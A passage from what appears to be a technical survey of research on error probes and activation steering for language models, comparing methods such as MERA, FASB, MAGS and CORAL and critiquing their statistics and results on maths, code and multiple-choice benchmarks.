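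The probe can trigger three responses, up to three times per solution. Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work. Replacing the previous step makes the model write that step again. Branch-and-pick draws four versions of the current step and keeps the one with the lowest error score. The table totals the paper's results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted solutions.

| Response | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
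|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Replacing the previous step | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points |

Both gains could easily be luck. If corrected and spoiled answers were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 16 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 38% of the time. Goel and colleagues prefer branch-and-pick because it spoils few answers, and with Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four and spoiled none. But generation took about ten times as much compute. They do not report results for choosing randomly among the four versions, which would show whether the probe's ranking mattered, or for a majority vote among ten full solutions, which would have used about the same compute.

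The probe learned to detect a wrong number in the preceding text, which may explain why its alarms helped so little. All four versions in branch-and-pick follow the same wrong number, so differences between their scores may have little to do with which version is right. Replacing the previous step removes the number, and it reduced the share of solutions that set off the probe from nearly all to 32–39%. But the four models that answered without extended reasoning solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so most of their failures had other causes.

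### Asking the model to recheck

Rechecking uses the probe to decide which answers the model should revise:

1. The model writes an answer, and the probe scores it.
2. If the score is above the threshold, the system asks the model to find and correct its mistake.
3. The model writes a second answer, and the system returns that one.

Piotrowski and colleagues used LiLaVe's scores to choose which answers a model should recheck. They told the model that its solution contained mistakes, whether or not it did. Rechecking every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, because the model changed many right answers. When it rechecked only low-scoring answers, accuracy rose substantially on linear equations and on the harder of two sets of school maths problems, and slightly on the other two sets. These gains are for the best threshold on each set, which could not show a loss because the thresholds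 tried included never rechecking.

In the example of 100 answers, suppose a recheck corrects a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils 40% of the right ones. Rechecking all of them corrects 10 and spoils 24, so accuracy falls from 60% to 46%. Rechecking only the 44 flagged answers corrects 8 and spoils about 5, so accuracy rises to 63%. But replacing each flagged answer with one fresh, independent draw would raise accuracy to 74% for about the same computation. Rechecking makes more sense when the model would repeat its mistake in a fresh draw. Piotrowski and colleagues did not compare rechecking with redrawing.

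### Telling the model what is wrong

An error probe does not identify the mistake. This matters little for redrawing or choosing among candidates, because the correction comes from another sample, but much more for rechecking, because the model has to find the mistake itself. A probe that scores each step can at least indicate where to look. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) cites 2024 work by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models struggle to find errors but can correct them when given their location.

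Their own system checks equations numerically, without reading activations, and gives the model more than the location of an error. While the model reasons, a program extracts each completed equation and computes both sides, using sample values for any variables. If the sides disagree, the system deletes everything the model wrote after that line and adds a short message, for example that the line is wrong because the left side is −0.193147 and the right side is 0.140186. The model then continues and has to work out the correction itself.

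On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five runs each, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote 6% to 7% more tokens, and each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A majority vote would need many more tokens, since the smallest useful vote takes three answers. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved in some runs but not in others. Resampling would also help with many of these problems, but it would take more computation.

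The method raised accuracy on flagged answers by 10.2 points, even though many flags were unnecessary. Without intervention, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but the checker would have flagged more than half of all its answers, so at least 15 in every 100 answers were flagged but right. Some of the flagged equations in these answers may hold only under the problem's assumptions, and in other cases the model may have corrected itself later. Elimelech and colleagues did not test a vague warning at the same place, of the kind a probe could trigger, so it is unclear how much the numbers in the message helped.

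Goel and colleagues' results roughly indicate how much knowing the type of error could help. Replacing the previous step corrected seven answers and spoiled one when the error was a wrong unit, but corrected two and spoiled four when it was a wrong percentage base. Using the best response to each type of error would have raised accuracy by about 15 points, twice the gain from the best single response. That figure is too optimistic because the best responses were chosen and evaluated on the same 65 solutions, with only 9 to 16 of each type. It also assumes a classifier for error types, which they have not built.

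An external check gives this kind of detail only when a program can test the claim. Elimelech and colleagues' checker found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It cannot detect a misread question or a bad strategy carried out with correct algebra. A probe can score those answers too, but the system then has to get the correction from another sample.

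## Steering activations away from predicted error

Instead of drawing another sample, a system can use activation steering, which adds a vector v to an activation h while the model writes:

h′ = h + v

If w is the error direction, the obvious choice of steering vector is v = −λw, with a fixed strength λ. Adding v lowers the probe's score by λ‖w‖² for every activation, whether the score was high or low. A λ large enough to correct wrong answers may therefore also break right ones.

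In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) measured how steering strength affected how many MATH-500 maths problems a model solved. They tested Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.8% of the problems without steering. With ITI on 48 heads, it solved 48.8% at strength 0.5, 47.2% at strength 1 and 21.4% at strength 5.

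Other methods use the probe to decide when to steer. An early example, *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024), decides before the model writes anything. Its classifier takes the average activation of the prompt as input. If it estimates the chance of a right answer at 30% or less, a second small network computes a vector, which the system adds to the activation of the prompt's last token. The researchers trained this second network on questions the model had got wrong, to move the last token's activation towards the one the model has after reading the question together with the right answer. When GPT-4o compared steered and unsteered answers to questions people had typed into Google, the steered answers had a higher win rate, by an average of 34.4 percentage points. This figure doesn't measure a gain in accuracy, although the abstract describes the steered answers as "34.4%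 more factual".

### The smallest edit that reaches a threshold

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use the probe to set the strength as well. Their method, MERA, has a linear probe that predicts the model's error, defined as one minus the probability the model gives to the right label. MERA looks for the shortest vector that brings the predicted error down to a threshold α:

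minimise ‖v‖² subject to w·(h + v) ≤ α

If w·h is already at or below α, the shortest vector is zero and MERA leaves the activation alone. Otherwise v must lower the score by w·h − α. Any v is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles adds length without changing the score, so the shortest v has none of it and equals cw for some number c. The new score is then w·h + c‖w‖². Setting it equal to α gives

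v = ((α − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

For w = (0.3, 0.4), h = (2, 1) and α = 0.5, the predicted error is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0, and ‖w‖² is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. This gives c = (0.5 − 1.0)/0.25 = −2 and v = cw = (−0.6, −0.8). The edit moves the activation to (1.4, 0.2), where the predicted error is 0.5. The edit has length 1, while changing only the first entry would take a shift of 1.67 to reach the same predicted error. For an activation with a predicted error of 0.6, the edit would be a fifth as long.

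The paper's one-line version of this rule has a sign error. It sets the strength to the larger of 0 and (α − w·h)/‖w‖². This is zero whenever the predicted error is above the threshold, so the activation in the example would not change. When the predicted error is below the threshold, the strength is positive and would raise the predicted error. The rule should take the smaller of the two, as in the derivation above.

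MERA trains a separate probe for each layer and edits the activations in every layer at every token, including prompt tokens. In Hedström and colleagues' tests, this worked better than editing only the best layer or only the generated tokens. The formula guarantees a lower probe score, but a lower score doesn't show that the answer has improved, so they choose α by measuring accuracy.

### Calibrating the threshold

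Hedström and colleagues try ten values of α between 0 and 1 on a calibration set of labelled examples. For each value they measure Δ, the change in accuracy that steering produces, and accept the value only if

Δ > √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

Here K is the number of thresholds tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the permitted chance of accepting a threshold that does not help. MERA uses the accepted threshold with the largest gain. If no threshold is accepted, it does not steer on that task.

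With ten thresholds, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the right-hand side is √(7.60/2,000), or 0.062, so steering must gain more than 6.2 percentage points. This bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, which applies to accuracy but not to a change in accuracy. When measuring a change, each example counts as +1 if steering corrects it, −1 if steering spoils it and 0 otherwise. These values span a range of 2 instead of 1, which doubles the bound to 12.3 points. The printed rule is therefore too lenient to support the paper's guarantee.

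The calibration sets in the experiments had only 210 to 250 examples. At that size the printed bound is 12.3 to 13.5 points and the corrected one is about 25 to 27, so requiring a gain above either would reject many useful edits. Comparing the number of corrected answers with the number spoiled would be a less demanding test. Suppose steering corrects 30 of 250 answers and spoils 5. That gain of 10 points fails both bounds. But if steering were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least this favourable would occur only about once in 90,000 tests, which is strong evidence that steering helps, even after allowing for ten thresholds being tested.

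The published results do not seem to follow the printed rule either. On one task, MERA steered an instruction-tuned Gemma model that was right 90% of the time without steering and so could gain at most 10 points. A threshold could have passed only if the model had been less accurate than that on the calibration set and steering had been nearly perfect.

### Large gains on labels, little on knowledge questions

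The experiments covered six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B. In three of the five tasks, the models gave a simple label. They answered yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, sorted text messages into spam and genuine ones, or classified the sentiment of financial text. In the other two, they answered high-school and professional knowledge questions from MMLU.

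The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after MERA. The model's answer is the most probable label at the end of the prompt. The second figure in each cell is the starting accuracy plus the reported change. The last row gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label in the dataset.

| Model | Yes/no | Spam | Sentiment | MMLU high school | MMLU professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
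| Llama, base | 34 → 69 | 13 → 89 | 6 → 6 | 19 → 19 | 27 → 27 |
| Llama, tuned | 44 → 69 | 89 → 89 | 24 → 24 | 20 → 46 | 44 → 44 |
| Gemma, base | 45 → 68 | 11 → 17 | 12 → 55 | 15 → 15 | 26 → 26 |
| Gemma, tuned | 64 → 69 | 22 → 22 | 90 → 92 | 17 → 20 | 44 → 44 |
| Qwen, base | 36 → 66 | 36 → 89 | 36 → 36 | 27 → 26 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen, tuned | 33 → 69 | 11 → 89 | 7 → 72 | 32 → 32 | 20 → 28 |
| Commonest label | 68 | 86 | 55 | 31 | – |

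Gains on the label tasks were very large for some models and absent for others. On MMLU, steering mostly had no effect. The tuned Llama model was an exception, rising from 20% to 46%, but its gain shrank to one percentage point when Hedström and colleagues scored the answer the model actually wrote.

Most of the large gains bring accuracy close to the figures in the last row. On the yes-or-no task, all six models finish between 66% and 69%, and 67.5% of the answers in that dataset are "no". On the spam task, several unsteered models scored exactly 10.8% and one scored 89.2%. These figures add up to 100%, as expected if the low-scoring models always gave the rarer label and the high-scoring one always gave the more common label. Steering may therefore have moved many models from habitually giving one label to habitually giving the other, without helping them tell the cases apart. The tuned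 Qwen model's 72% on sentiment is harder to explain this way, since always giving the most common label there would score only 55%. The paper does not compare MERA with always giving the most common label.

MERA was still much safer than steering with a fixed strength. Fixed-strength steering along the same probe direction usually had almost no effect. Along the direction of a probe trained to classify answers as right or wrong, it removed 88% of the errors in one case and left no right answers in others. MERA's losses were small. The paper's main table shows many zeros, but for some of those entries its table of raw accuracy changes has values from −4 to +8 points.

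### Deleting the error before steering

Because a probe often fires only after the model has written the wrong words, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, delete the most recent text before they steer. Their method, FASB, works as follows:

1. They train a probe on each attention head's output at the end of true and false answers, and keep the 24 heads whose probes are most accurate.
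2. After each token, the system averages the 24 probes' estimates of the chance that the answer is going wrong. Call this average p.
3. If p exceeds a threshold β, the system deletes the last ten tokens.
4. The model writes the rest of the answer while the system adds each probe's weights to its head's output, multiplied by p·α. The probes predict truthfulness, so adding their weights steers away from error.

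In FASB, α is the steering strength, not a threshold as in MERA. At the best setting for open-ended answers (α = 60, β = 0.4), the multiplier jumps from zero to 24 when p crosses the threshold β, while MERA's edit grows gradually from zero. FASB also starts steering only once per answer, then keeps the same strength until the end without checking whether p has fallen.

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Two judge models classified each answer, one for truth and one for informativeness, and the main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The table compares variants of the method, and its last column gives multiple-choice accuracy.

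| Variant | Open-ended score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| ITI, same strength on every answer | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |
| FASB without deleting tokens | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| FASB | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| FASB with one strength for all flagged answers | 82.1 | 43.0 |
| FASB, restarting the whole answer | 81.6 | 48.8 |
| Checking the finished answer, then restarting it | 82.0 | 50.7 |

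Deleting the flagged text made the largest difference. Restarting the whole answer worked at least as well as going back ten tokens, so the main advantage of the shorter deletion is saving computation. On open-ended answers, using one fixed steering strength for all flagged answers scored slightly higher than making the strength proportional to p.

Steering raised the share of true answers from 66.8% to 93.9% but lowered the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 85.8%. At α = 100, 97.8% of the answers were true and only 18.5% were informative, which gives a score of 18.1. A model can avoid false statements by saying very little, and this setting would have ranked higher if only truth had been measured.

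The unsteered score of 66.5 may not be a fair baseline. At α = 2, where steering should have almost no effect, only 84.35% of the answers were informative. The rate was the same at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which few answers are likely to reach. Something other than steering, such as different generation settings, probably explains most of the drop from 99.5%. The runs with these high thresholds scored about 55, so the benefit of steering may be larger than it appears in the table. Steering without deletion may also be mildly helpful rather than harmful.

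Cheng and colleagues also ran FASB on six other multiple-choice tasks, where average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.8%. Most of the gain came from StoryCloze, where the model picks the better ending to a story (60.2% to 93.5%); COPA, a test of cause and effect (64.4% to 90.0%); and a test of whether one sentence follows from another (63.5% to 80.0%). On MMLU, accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 62.4%, while two methods with fixed vectors reached 62.6% and 63.8%.

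Multiple-choice tests may overstate how well the method works. If the system steers each option by an amount that depends on the probes' score for that option, the probes can influence the ranking directly, without the model reaching a better answer. That would also explain why proportional steering strength helped on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions but not when the model wrote its own answers.

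### Correcting a few attention heads after drift

Long solutions contain many correct steps that steering could damage. Li and colleagues therefore designed MAGS, which monitors one to three attention heads and edits a head's output only when that output has drifted from what is normal in correct solutions.

The method samples up to eight solutions per problem and keeps the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For each head and problem, it subtracts the average output in right solutions from the average in wrong ones, which holds problem difficulty fixed. It then uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for most of these differences across problems.

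These directions form the rows of a matrix B. During generation, MAGS measures how far a head's output a lies from μ, its average over all right solutions, along those directions only:

drift = ‖B(a − μ)‖²

The threshold is a high percentile of the drift at tokens in right solutions. Above it, MAGS replaces the output with

a′ = a − α BᵀB(a − μ)

where α is again a strength, between 0 and 1. Suppose there is a single direction, (1, 0), and a − μ is (3, 2). The drift is 3² = 9. If the threshold is 4 and α is 1, the edit changes the difference to (0, 2), removing the first entry and leaving the second alone. MERA would stop at the threshold, while MAGS at full strength goes all the way back to the average. The squared distance also ignores sign, so an output that lies far from the average in the opposite direction to typical errors triggers the same correction.

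The table compares accuracy in per cent for two models. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks.

| Model and test set | Unsteered | ITI | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 56.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 56.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4b, MATH-500 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
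| Gemma-4-E4b, GSM8K | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4b, HumanEval | 56.0 | 46.3 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4b, MBPP | 58.7 | 55.7 | 60.4 |

MAGS improved on the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, but the gains are small for tests of this size. The paper's headline improvement of up to 10.8% is relative and corresponds to the 5.2-point gain on MATH-500. The 95% confidence intervals for that comparison overlap, at 42.8% to 51.6% without steering and 48.6% to 57.4% with it. On HumanEval, Llama solved seven more problems out of 164 with steering. Comparing the steered and unsteered models problem by problem would detect smaller differences, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

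The 53.0% is also the best of six settings that Li and colleagues tried on MATH-500 itself. Both settings with α = 1 reached it, and the four with weaker corrections scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. ITI's 49.8% is the best of nine settings, so comparing the 53.0% with ITI's score is fairer than comparing it with the unsteered model's.

MAGS showed its clearest advantage over a fixed vector with Gemma on programming tasks, where it raised HumanEval accuracy by more than four points while ITI lowered it by almost ten. The two methods were nearly tied on maths problems with Gemma. ITI did better at steering GPT-OSS-20B to write chemically valid molecules, raising the valid share from 50.4% to 57.8%, compared with 54.8% for MAGS, though its molecules were predicted to bind less strongly to the target protein.

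### Correcting answer probabilities

A probe can also correct the model's answer probabilities without changing its activations. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. The method runs the model on the question followed by each option in turn, and averages the activations at one layer over the option's tokens. A small neural network uses this average to predict how much must be added to the model's probability for the option to reach the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The method shifts these predictions so that they sum to zero across the options and adds them to the model's probabilities. It then sets any negative results to zero and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

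Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, and the network predicts corrections of −0.25, +0.35, −0.05 and −0.05. Adding the corrections gives 0.25, 0.65, 0.05 and 0.05, so the system picks the second option instead of the first. This is closer to choosing among candidates than to steering, the term Miao and colleagues use, so the network only has to score the options well.

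The tests used one network trained on CommonsenseQA and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and another trained on MMLU. The table averages the results over three 7-billion-parameter models.

| Test set | Network trained on similar questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Yes | 58.5% | 73.0% |
| MMLU | Yes | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | 76.3% | 77.2% |
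| OpenBookQA | No | 49.4% | 63.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | No | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| Math-MC | No | 47.2% | 49.1% |

The 10% average gain that the abstract reports on the first three test sets is relative. The absolute gain is 5.9 percentage points, about four-fifths of it from RACE. On the four unfamiliar sets, the average gain is 7.6 points, mostly from two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. These gains suggest that the network learned more than the wording of its training options.

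Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73% on MMLU but only 50% on OpenBookQA, whose elementary science questions should be easier. The length and wording of an option affect its probability, as in Azaria and Mitchell's example about drinking water, and the network may partly be correcting for this. Showing the model all the options and asking for a letter would be a stronger baseline.

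CORAL also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, the average gap fell from 18.5 to 3.3 percentage points. This helps a system decide when to decline to answer. But the method needs a fixed list of answer options, so it cannot correct an answer while the model writes it.

### Models that return to the question

A model can also undo some of the effect of steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering every token towards an unrelated subject. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards human body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100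 and the second 75, although the steering continued throughout.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Differences in size, design or training could explain the gap between models. The count also misses any answer in which a model returns to the subject without saying so.

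The model can restart without detecting the edit to its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of these off-topic answers to the same model without steering, and it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. About 95% of those restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of restarts under steering. The model can therefore notice the problem by reading its own text, and continued steering makes the correction harder.

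It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers had the steered model continue from either its own correction or an on-topic passage of the same length. Compared with steering with neither text, the on-topic passage raised the relevance score by 21.8 points and the model's own correction raised it by 45.8. The wording of the correction may simply be a stronger reminder of the question, or the model may be counteracting the steering internally.

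McKenzie and colleagues did not test vectors from error probes, so it is unknown how often large models would resist them. If steering succeeds in avoiding an error, the output should contain less visibly wrong text to trigger a restart. Resistance would then mostly limit the damage when steering goes wrong, though a model could also misclassify a correct answer as an error and abandon it.

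## Why a direction that detects errors often fails to correct them

Suppose a model adds 27 and 15 but fails to carry the one, so it gets 32 instead of 42. One entry in its activations stores the carried digit, and a second rises whenever a total does not match a rough estimate of the sum. The missing carry causes the error, and the error raises the second entry. A probe that reads only the second entry can detect such errors reliably, but setting that entry back to its normal value does not restore the carry, so the answer stays 32.

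Training a probe gives the most weight to whatever separates right from wrong answers most cleanly, whether it is a cause of the error or an effect. Suppose the error shifts both entries by 1 on average. Within each class of answers, right or wrong, the carry entry has a variance of 4, because it also depends on which numbers the model is adding. The second entry, the effect, has a variance of only 0.25. If the entries vary independently, the best linear probe weights each one by its average shift divided by its variance, which is 1/4 = 0.25 for the carry entry and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second entry. An edit of length 1 along these weights changes the carry entry by only 0.06. An edit of the same length along the difference between the average right and average wrong activations changes it by 0.71, about eleven times as much.

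### Better detectors can be worse steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed a range of directions with one formula:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers. The matrix Σ records how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researchers choose. A small λ corrects for the variance, as the probe in the example does. A very large λ gives a direction along Δμ. The researchers set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This kept any direction from looking better just because it disturbed the model more.

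For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ scored 0.60 to 0.89. But directions closer to Δμ worked better for steering. The best truthfulness probe shifted the model's preference from false to true answers 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

Choosing Δμ instead of the probe's weights is therefore a sensible default, but it does not guarantee a correction. In the addition example, Δμ changes the effect as much as the carry. *Detection Without Correction* reports that steering along such a difference corrected no answers.

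### Four attempts to use one error signal

Yuan and colleagues made the broadest attempt to use a probe's signal to improve answers. They trained linear probes on the last token of solutions to 100 MATH-500 problems, and tested some of the probes on another 200 problems.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
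| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |

Oddly, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved fewer problems than the 3-billion-parameter one, which suggests that some of its failures came from something other than bad mathematics, such as a length limit. A probe on the last token could easily recognise a solution that was cut off. Cut-off solutions cannot fully explain the probes' success, because a probe on the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions already had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. But the first step can also reveal how hard the problem is, so this probe may have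 been detecting difficulty.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal in four ways. They steered against the error direction, used the probe to choose among several solutions, and asked the model to revise its answers. They also tried activation patching, copying activations from a correct attempt into a wrong attempt at the same problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Condition | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
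|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | None | 53 | 60 |
| | Strength 2 | 55 | 62 |
| | Strength 8 | 47 | 64 |
| Best of 12 | Random choice | 56 | 72 |
| | Probe's choice | 62 | 70 |
| | Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Retry | None | 60 | 70 |
| | Every answer | 57 | 67 |
| | Only answers known to be wrong | 61 | 71 |
| Patching | None | 65 | 33 |
| | Full replacement | 35 | 33 |
| | Half-and-half mixture | 0 | 7 |
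| | Subtracting the error direction instead | 65 | 47 |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" and compare the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it.

### Testing the claim that the signal is not causal

Two of the four tests, choosing among solutions and asking for a revision, don't change the activations, so they provide no evidence about causation. Best-of-12 failed because the probe ranked solutions badly. At least one of the twelve solutions was correct for 88% to 91% of the problems, so a better ranking could have improved the results substantially.

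The data on that ranking are limited. Yuan and colleagues drew five attempts at each of 50 problems, and only 13 to 24 of those problems, depending on the model, had both right and wrong attempts. In four models without extended reasoning, wrong attempts scored 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probe would score a wrong attempt higher than a right one 54% to 69% of the time. In the DeepSeek reasoning model, right attempts scored slightly higher.

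The retry test mostly measures how well the model can revise. Even when Yuan and colleagues used the true answers to select which solutions to retry, accuracy rose by only one point, so a perfect probe would have gained no more than that. Retrying can work when the model can fix its mistake. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) used a probe to decide when vision-language models should recheck their count of the objects in a picture. Accuracy rose on all four test sets, by up to 16.24 percentage points. When the spread of the output probabilities triggered the recheck instead, accuracy fell on two of the four.

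The steering test does edit activations, but not always away from error. It uses

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the error direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength. If h·ŵ, the amount of the activation that lies along the error direction, was c before the edit, it becomes (1 − α)c. With α = 2, an activation at +3 moves to −3, which lowers its error score, but one at −3 moves to +3, which raises it. The edit therefore pushes some activations towards error. Small average changes in accuracy are hard to interpret when the edit works in both directions.

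In both models, patching did less damage when it replaced the activation completely than when it mixed the two attempts' activations half-and-half. This weakens what looks like the strongest evidence, the 3-billion-parameter model's drop to 0% under half-and-half mixing. If the right attempt's activation carried no useful information, using more of it should not have helped. The mixture more likely failed because it matched neither attempt. Activations store the numbers and steps of their own solution, and two solutions to the same problem can take different routes.

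Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show that copying activations works when the contexts match. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 500 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they used something's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the full activation at the name from the common-name question into the alias question raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of a single feature that tracks whether the model recognises a name lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

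In the last row of Yuan and colleagues' patching results, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which points against their conclusion. However, all of that model's patching percentages fit a test of just 15 attempts, in which case the rise would be from five right answers to seven. A test that small can't show whether steering works. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes the steering result more cautiously, as a failure to raise accuracy consistently in two models, and these experiments support no stronger claim.

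### Directions that right answers also need

Larger experiments on medical questions point to a different reason for failure. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each question ten times. If at least 60% of the attempts were right, Liu classified the long wrong ones as overthinking. A linear probe separated overthinking errors from right answers with 81.5% accuracy. It was much weaker at separating them from other errors, where its accuracy was 71.6% and always choosing the more common type would have scored 66.7%.

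Liu then tested 29 steering settings on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering along the direction for each error type changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4, so a small benefit remains possible. Liu argues that the combined results make even a gain of 2.5 points extremely unlikely, but the calculation treats the settings as independent although they were tested on the same questions.

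The edits were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers, depending on the setting, and the same code worked when used to make the model refuse requests. Steering from wrong towards right answers along the direction that all error types share lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 3.6 points. Removing random directions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points.

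This does not fit the thermometer comparison, because deleting a pure readout should do no harm. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly, or is part of that computation. Either way, the direction has a causal role, but changing it by a fixed amount disrupts right answers along with wrong ones. A small neural network that adapted the edit to each activation did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 right ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025), though with so many methods tested, this could still be due to chance.

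Reading the same model's activations was more useful than changing them. A probe for telling right answers from wrong ones had an AUROC of 0.61 on the new questions, compared with 0.57 for the best of five measures of output uncertainty. Answering only the 60% of questions with the best probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Using the probe to choose among ten attempts raised accuracy by 5.3 points to 70.7%, though a majority vote reached 72.7%. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but changing the prompt to do this lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

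### Errors that need different repairs

A fixed vector makes the same change to every answer, but wrong answers can need different changes. This is clearest in code, where one program needs `<=` instead of `<` and another needs a different algorithm. Both fail their tests, so a probe trained on pass or fail gives them the same label.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, looked for a way to correct errors in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps. Many parts of a program can still change after the first signs of an error. In six such models, the difference between the average activations of passing and failing programs ranked attempts at the same task with AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. The signal remained when programs differed only by small edits, such as `<` in place of `<=`, so it did not reflect only style. But in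 DiffuCoder-7B it scored 0.842, barely better than output confidence at 0.838.

Steering DiffuCoder towards passing programs lowered its success rate from 43.3% to 38.8%. Steering it towards failing ones lowered the rate to 29.8%, and random directions of the same size left it at 42.9% on average. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards passing programs and 5 when steered towards failing ones. The direction clearly affects whether the code works, but only for the worse. Damaging a working program does not require knowing which line to fix, but Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general pass-or-fail signal is too coarse to repair a faulty one.

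In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which individual steps can be checked exactly. The model also writes down when it goes back to try another route. For example, given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, then go back and find 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. A probe on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that reached about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

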